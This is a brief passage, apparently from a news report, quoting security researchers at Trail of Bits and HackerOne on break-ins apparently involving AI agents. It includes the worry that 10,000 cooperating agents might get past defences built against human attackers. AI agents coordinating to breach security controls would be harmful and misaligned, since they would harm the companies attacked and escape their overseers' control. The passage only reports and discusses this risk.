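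Outsiders can study the break-ins without taking the companies at their word. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practices might be the most achievable first step. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne was less comfortable, because 10,000 cooperating agents may eventually find a way past defences designed to stop human attackers.
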